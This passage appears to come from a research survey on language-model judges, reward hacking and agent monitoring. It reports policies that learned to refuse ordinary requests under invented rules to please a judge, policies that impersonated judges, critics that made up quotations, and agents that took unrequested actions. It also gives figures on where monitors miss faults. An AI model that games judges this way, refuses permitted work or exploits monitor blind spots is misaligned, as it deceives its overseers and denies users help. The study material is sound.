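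With best-of-n sampling, the lowest score and the penalised average showed no overoptimisation, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. The plain average overoptimised when the labels were noisy, because one badly wrong judge can still raise the average. With noisy labels, the ensembles reached a final gold score up to about 75% higher than a single judge did. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single judge needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

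In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. At each model size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a judge. The 25 judges of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two judges from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both tasks for which the researchers report this. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

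Ensembles of judges from different pretraining runs resisted exploitation better than ensembles that shared one, and both did better than single judges. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble, which had worked well for Coste and colleagues, was generally worse here than taking the average or the median. Training on comparisons doesn't fix each judge's zero point, so the lowest score was only meaningful once the researchers added a training term that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

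Some exploits worked against every ensemble because all of its judges overrated the same outputs. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. Adding judges helps little when their errors are this similar, because training rewards the model for exploiting the errors they share.

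These three studies used models that are very small by current standards. Some later work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need, and *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions versions that share one network between several scoring heads or average the judges' parameters into a single model. Another approach has the judge do more reasoning before it gives a score.

### When the gold standard is fooled too

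A judge that writes out its reasoning usually scores better on fixed tests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, tested whether such a judge also gives better results when a policy trains against it. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. It scored, from 0 to 9, answers to a wide range of requests, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

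The judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to give the score directly. The main reasoning judges had 4 or 8 billion, because reasoning made larger ones too expensive. The researchers first trained the reasoning judges to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores (distillation), then used GRPO to train them to match its scores. They then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

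Most policies trained against judges without reasoning eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak in the gold score, but none prevented the fall. Policies trained against the distilled reasoning judges improved on both scores, with the gold score rising slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

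| Judge | Reasoning | Agreement with gold standard | Policy's final gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | No | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, with criteria from gpt-oss-120b | No | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, without distillation | Yes | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, without distillation | Yes | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, with distillation | Yes | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, with distillation | Yes | 89.3 | High |

The agreement figures are corrected for chance, with 100 as perfect agreement. They would have been a poor guide for choosing a judge. Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to a low gold score, and two 4-billion-parameter judges whose agreement differed by less than a point led to opposite results.

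When Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule as its reason, and add text that praised the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. gpt-oss-120b gave these useless answers high marks, so the scores alone would have made a strong case for distilled reasoning judges. The researchers had already put rules against manipulation into gpt-oss-120b's instructions, and further changes aimed at this trick did not help.

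The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A policy trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs scored 90.8% there and 86.2% on difficult prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3 model. Both policies were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model than Gemini 2.5 or o3. The Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, so the trick's success depended partly on the policy.

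A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so an exploit that worked on them also worked on gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning judges trained without distillation led to ordinary reward hacking, with low gold scores, which fits this explanation, but the study doesn't test it directly. In any design that uses a gold model, a falling gold score is good evidence that the policy is exploiting the judge it is trained against. A rising gold score can mean that the policy has improved or that it is exploiting both judges, and someone has to look at the answers to find out which.

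The reasoning judges also needed a lot of compute. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens per verdict, and versions trained to write 43 or 200 tokens led to lower gold scores on average. Training a policy took about 120 hours on 32 graphics processors, with another 32 to run the judge.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy?

Mathematics doesn't need a gold model that can be fooled, because a program can check the final answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to test whether how badly a judge gets exploited depends mainly on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy. If the lead matters most, the judge would have to improve whenever the policy does.

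The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Eight untrained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, served as judges in 12 pairings. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. It gave a probability that the solution was correct, without writing any reasoning. Wang measured each judge's ability before the policy was trained, as the chance that it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). Wang then set a pass mark at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers. The table shows six of the pairings.

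| Judge | Policy | Judge's ability | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Policy's accuracy, before and after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45%, 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27%, 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16%, 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28%, 76% | 33%, 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27%, 89% | 33%, 21% |
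| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22%, 54% | 61%, 61% |

Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings. Rewarding the 1.5-billion-parameter policy for correct answers instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy could have learned more from a better reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers. The exploits were mostly fluent but wrong solutions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one in which every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

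The results suggest that a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. Over the 12 pairings, more able judges ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69, while the correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30 and could easily have been chance. In one planned comparison, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy, yet it came to accept half of the wrong answers it would once have rejected in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. Size alone was a poor guide across model families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

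Twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one judge was smaller than its policy. That judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about oversight of a much stronger model. The judges were untrained and could not reason in writing. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, ran the experiments and wrote the manuscript under his direction, and that he checked the results.

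A simple test before training was more informative in Wang's study than in the reasoning-judge study. Wang's judges ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 in ability, whereas most of the fine-tuned judges were within a few points of one another. A fixed test can probably rule out a bad judge, but it seems much less able to pick the best of several good ones.

### Debate as a source of reward

A developer who can't afford a better judge can try to help a weak one by having models debate the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether this improves the judge's labels. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

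The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no clear effect in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and it rose mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the groups. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the other two pairings, the researchers reviewed some of the judge's correct verdicts. The judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one, where it mostly summarised the arguments instead.

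A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts, so the method needs only one extra call to the stronger model for each answer. But no policy was trained on these labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would learn to exploit their errors.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human preferences. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The same model learned to act as both solver and critic. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

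Without the critic, the judge's score rose while answer accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text in which the policy impersonated the judge or a critic. With the critic, that behaviour did not develop, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%), while training on verified answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more to a developer than the two-point gain, because without verified answers the developer can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training then.

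The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50–150 words, and think that without some such restriction, models in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge further, the critic bluffed and made up quotations. Letting the solver reply then made up for much of the judge's weakness, although replies had not improved the labels in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. A critic that stayed fixed while the solver trained worked no better than no critic.

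Debate also makes training slower. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and used half of each batch to train the critic. A program checked the answers, so the accuracy gain is real, whereas a higher score from a gold model might not reflect better answers. However, the evidence is limited to mathematics. A judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one on a question of taste or harm.

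### Testing a safety judge before it becomes a reward

Harm is a harder thing to check than a sum. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) propose a series of tests for judges that return a probability that a response is harmful, and apply them mainly to Jev, a commercial judge. Such a judge often forms the first stage of a cascade. The danger in training is that the policy moves its harmful answers to where the judge is confidently wrong, so that they never reach the stronger judge. The tests have four stages:

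1. Before training, the developer fixes the question put to the judge and picks a confidence threshold above which it is at least 95% accurate on a small labelled set.
2. The judge scores a larger set of human-labelled responses, which shows the direction of its errors. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and raised no confident false alarms.
3. A policy trains against the judge while two other models track the harmful responses that the judge confidently passes.
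4. People label a sample of responses from the end of training.

The third stage needs to measure both the share and the number of harmful answers that the judge passes. Suppose a policy gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000 at first, and the judge confidently passes 15 of them. Later, the policy gives 10 harmful answers and the judge passes 5. The share has risen from 15% to 50%, but the number has fallen from 15 to 5. Lee and colleagues reject a judge only if the number rises.

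The amount of harm the judge missed fell in all 11 training runs that used Jev's probability directly as the reward, although in four of them the fall was too small to rule out chance. It rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs that rounded the probability to pass or fail. Yet in those same two runs, the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have approved a reward that increased the harm the judge missed. Rounding also gave all eight answers to a prompt the same reward in 92% of groups, compared with 70% to 75% for the probability, and such groups give GRPO no training signal.

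With WildGuard, an open safety model, as the reward, one tracking model found no change in the share of harmful prompts that got harmful responses, while the other found an increase in both runs, from 0.95% to 2.01% in the clearer case. Many of the responses the second model flagged opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for, and the first model rarely counted these as harmful. If the researchers had used the first model as their only gold standard, they would have missed the problem.

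The human labels, by contrast, showed that the main tracking model had overstated missed harm by a factor of seven to nine. People judged only 13.3% of the responses that Jev confidently passed and the tracking model flagged to be harmful. The two annotators often disagreed, and they never both labeled a confident miss "harmful". Two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of the ten responses whose final human label was harmful.

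Most of this testing is cheap. Rescoring 4,324 test responses with a new version of Jev cost $0.14, and the judge's fees for a training run with the probability reward came to about $2. These figures exclude the cost of computing for the training runs and of the annotators' time. The researchers fixed only the first stage's rule in advance and derived the other pass criteria from the same runs they report, so the tests still need to be tried on a new judge.

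### Fresh human checks during training

People can also check a policy while it trains, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, which gives the developer a chance to stop training or retrain the judge before an exploit spreads. Ye and Benton refreshed the feedback for language models using a stronger model rather than people. Lee and colleagues used human labellers, but they labelled only 200 responses from the last 50 steps, and their labels were not used in training.

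How many answers people need to read depends on how common the exploit is. The false refusals in the reasoning-judge study appeared in every answer the researchers inspected, so reading ten would have exposed them. Rarer faults require larger samples. In the main run with Jev's probability as the reward, 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts were harmful but confidently passed by late training, according to the tracking model. At that rate, a random sample of 200 would contain no such response about a third of the time.

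Lee and colleagues grouped responses by the verdicts of Jev and the main tracking model, so that people saw more of the cases where the two disagreed. This finds errors that one judge makes and the other doesn't. An exploit that both judges miss appears only among the answers both approved, so people also have to review some of those, even though nearly all of them will be fine.

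## Do trained judges work on new models, new fields and real agents?

A judge can lose accuracy even if nobody trains a policy against it. When a developer replaces the coding assistant with a newer model, the judge has to assess answers unlike those in its training data.

### Newer models and new questions

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on olympiad-style mathematics problems. They collected answers from a group of older open models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a group of newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. All the models came out between June 2024 and March 2025, so the groups differ more in strength than in age. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising one model's style. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the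 right answer with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

The researchers trained three open models as judges on 70,000 pairs from one group or the other. The table shows how well the DPO-trained judges assessed the newer models' answers to problems outside the training set.

| Judge | Untrained | Trained on older models' answers | Then updated on newer models' answers | Trained only on newer models' answers |
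|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Judges trained on the newer answers did 4.3 to 7.0 points better than those trained on the older ones. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the difference was only 0.3 to 2.0 points, but those judges never reached 48% on the newer answers. With the two methods combined, the difference was 4.0 to 7.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 fields and depends more on knowledge, the differences were smaller, at 1.3 to 4.4 points.

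The outdated judges were still more accurate than untrained models, in two of the three cases by more than 25 points, so their training had lost only some of its value. They did worse on the newer answers than on the older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points depending on the judge and method. The untrained models also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the newer answers, so part of the drop came from those answers being harder to judge rather than from outdated training.

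Updating an old judge recovered little of the lost accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained the old judges further, on the newer answers. The updated judges gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, and remained 3.7 to 4.3 points behind the judges trained only on newer answers. The paper's conclusion that updating largely removes the advantage of training a new judge from scratch is inconsistent with these figures. The update took about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a judge trained from scratch, so a longer update might work better.

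Judges trained on newer models' answers can usually replace older judges. On older models' answers, they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the judges they would replace, so a developer with several models in service probably doesn't need a separate judge for each.

Trained judges often had more trouble with new problems than with new models. The largest judge, trained with both methods, scored 81.3% on fresh answers to problems from its training set and 71.1% on answers to new problems. The untrained model did about equally well on both sets, so the new problems weren't harder. A developer who tests a judge on the problems it was trained on can therefore overestimate its accuracy by about ten points.

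Refreshing a judge for each new model adds a recurring expense. Singh and colleagues took the labels in their experiments from known answers, but a judge of tone or helpfulness needs people to label each new model's output. If a refresh takes 2,000 labels at $5 each, and the judge gives a million verdicts before the next model arrives, the refresh adds $0.01 to each verdict. That doubles the price of the cheap judge in the earlier 10,000-case example.

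Checking whether a judge needs a refresh also takes labels. With 500 labelled pairs and an accuracy of about 65%, the margin of error is about four points, roughly as large as many of the losses in this study. Halving that margin takes 2,000 pairs, and by then the developer has already paid for the labels a refresh would need.

### Judging legal work

Moving to a specialist field changes both the questions and the standard for a good answer. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 40 judges on Chinese legal tasks, from reciting a statute to predicting a sentence and drafting an indictment. Legal annotators wrote marking criteria for each task, based on a reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro or a simple rule then scored model-written answers against the criteria, and the researchers selected pairs with a clear gap in score. Five master's students in law checked the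 pairs, and the researchers kept the 1,331 on which a student agreed with the automatic choice. Checking took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each pair kept.

Claude Opus 4.7, a general model not trained as a judge, did best, choosing the preferred answer in 86.9% of cases. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, two law students agreed with each other 83.9% of the time, excluding ties. By that measure, the best judge matches the label about as often as a second law student would. But the check is small, and the students aren't qualified lawyers. The benchmark also leaves out pairs on which the student and the automatic scorer disagreed, which are probably the hardest.

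Annotators agreed most often on the writing tasks, at 96%, even though these had the longest source material and were the hardest to compare directly. For these tasks, the researchers showed them the automatic scorer's reasons. This may have helped them find the important differences, but it may also have led them to the scorer's conclusion.

In Huang and colleagues' tests of legal judging, fine-tuning on general preferences usually helped models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a little. Of six fine-tuned judges that size, five scored 1.5 to 3.5 points higher than the general model they appear to be built on, and the sixth scored 0.3 points lower. Huang and colleagues conclude that general models make better legal judges than fine-tuned ones, which is true of the largest general models, but most of the fine-tuned judges they tested were small. Specialising in legal work didn't give LegalOne-8B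 an advantage either. It scored 74.7%, while the general model Qwen3-8B scored 75.7%.

The researchers also trained their own legal judges on up to 39,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5.2 chose the better answer in each pair using a reference answer, so the experiment tests field-specific training data but not human preference labels.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.7% | 65.8% |
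| Untrained, given the reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Reward model, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Reward model, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative judge, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Generative judge, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Training as a reward model raised the older Qwen2.5's score by about seven points but lowered Qwen3's. The larger set improved both generative judges, by 3.3 and 5.0 points. Giving untrained Qwen3 a reference answer worked better than any of the training. This suits a fixed test set, where an expert can write each reference once and the developer can reuse it for every new model. It doesn't help with a new question from a client, because nobody has written the answer yet. The comparison somewhat favours references, since the criteria behind the correct labels came from the same reference answers.

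Judges with better scores on the benchmark also made better choices on two other legal tests. Huang and colleagues had ten judges pick the best of four answers by a small model. Selection by Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average score from 51.0 without selection to 54.3, while selection by the weakest judge lowered it slightly. Each test used only 50 questions, and choosing among four answers puts much less pressure on a judge than reinforcement learning does.

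### Checking expert labellers

Automated judges can also check the answers that human experts write for training data. Scale AI, which sells such data and so has an interest in showing that its checks work, described one system for this in 2025. Normally, two experts in the field solve each problem separately and discuss any disagreement, and a third person does a final check. In the automated check, two language models solve the problem, then debate if they disagree with each other or with the proposed answer. Another model gives the verdict.

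On Scale's own set of more than 500 doctorate-level problems, this system caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. Across the company's tests, it also wrongly flagged correct answers more often, by an average of 29 percentage points. Half the answers in those tests were wrong, which makes the tradeoff look better than it would in normal work. If 90 of 1,000 answers were wrong and those rates held, the system would find about 53 more errors than the single model and raise about 264 more false alarms. Experts would then have to review about five more correct answers for each extra error they corrected.

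In production, Scale ran the check just before the final human review, and the share of items the reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1%. This is good evidence that the data improved, but it isn't a saving in labour, since people still did every step as before. Scale also doesn't report how many good answers the system sent back.

Scale also gave experts hints about possible mistakes while they worked. Among those who engaged with the hints, 87% changed a wrong answer to the right one, but only 15% of the experts engaged with them.

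### Grading coding agents

When an agent writes code, a judge has to read a whole session of commands and file changes. For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the British AI safety company Apollo Research had a language model insert faults into real coding sessions. The faults included exposed passwords, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions and security holes like the one in the database function. Sixteen models then rated the severity of 2,904 sessions from 1 to 10.

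Two of the company's examples show why a developer can't use the same alarm threshold for every judge. In one, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design.

| Judge | Unrequested production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rating | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
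| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If people review every session rated 7 or higher, they will see both sessions using GPT-5.5's ratings and neither using those of the other three judges. The average rating from Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 is 6.0 for the production run and 3.7 for the token session, so a threshold of 5 would separate them.

Over the full set, averaging improved the ratings only slightly. Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning cost $0.19 per session, and its ranking of the sessions correlated at 0.89 with the reference ranking. Opus 4.8 with reasoning cost $0.42 and reached 0.90. Adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the price to $0.89 and the correlation to 0.92. The 0.92 is probably an overestimate, because Apollo chose the best panel using the same sessions it reported results on. For a small budget, Apollo recommends Gemini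 3 Flash at $0.04, or $0.044 with GPT-5.4 Nano added.

A score from a second model was almost always better value than a second score from the same model. However, models from the same company often made the same errors. Within the Claude family, the correlation between errors reached 0.78, and at that level two judges count for only about 1.1 independent votes. Extended reasoning mostly helped the smaller models. For GPT-5.5, it added $0.10 per session and reduced the average error by only 0.05 points on the ten-point scale.

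Apollo Research can't tell from this data how many real faults a judge would catch. The reference ratings came from a series of language models that knew which fault had been inserted, so a judge scores well by agreeing with other language models. The researchers adjusted the rating process until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 sessions they reviewed by hand. This makes the ratings a reasonable basis for comparing judges, but it doesn't remove biases that the models share.

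The prices may also be too low, because each judge received only the criteria for the kind of fault in the session. A developer who doesn't know what went wrong may have to grade the session against all five sets of criteria, at up to five times the price.

A cheap judge also saves little when it accounts for only a small part of the system's cost. In one small experiment, an AI agent investigated models with implanted bad habits, such as inventing citations, and could ask a judge with 2 billion parameters to score suspicious replies. The agent used the judge in every investigation but took as many steps as it did without the judge, and the agent accounted for at least 97% of the running cost, so the judge saved nothing. Telling the agent to consult the judge early raised the cost by about 17%. In the larger runs that followed, the judge helped to identify one habit and hindered the search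 for another, with no clear benefit overall.

### What developers report about their own agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released figures on automated review of coding agents in real use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that decides whether the company's coding agent may take an action. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For most other actions, a model first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews it again, this time writing out its reasoning.

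The two steps form a cascade in which the second checks only the suspected faults found by the first. On 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full system blocked 0.4%. But the full system missed more faults, with the miss rate rising from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite its history.

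A blocked agent usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to manual approval. Anthropic's two accounts of the system don't give the share of actions that reach a person. The only related figure comes from one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

The newer account, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compares the automated check with human approval. Each of 1,053 paid testers did a coding task in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused less often as they tired, from about 17% early in a session to 5% after more than 50 requests.

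This is a large difference, but the testers had no code of their own at risk, and a developer protecting a live database might pay more attention. The result mainly supports automating routine approval requests, 97% of which Claude Code users approve. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems. The planted commands were plainly dangerous, so the 89% catch rate could be lower for subtler ones. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

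Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they're a poor guide to how often harm occurs in general.

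OpenAI's monitor reads sessions after the agent has acted. According to IT Brief Australia, it covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers. People saw at most one session in 10,000. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none of the real sessions received the highest severity rating. Even at Apollo's lowest price of $0.04 per session, grading ten million sessions would cost $400,000, so at this scale the judge may well cost more than the people who review its alerts.

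OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, as well as others. This is a useful check, but it covers only faults that somebody noticed. If one in 10,000 of the sessions the monitor passed contains a serious fault, people would need to read about 30,000 of those sessions to have a 95% chance of finding one.
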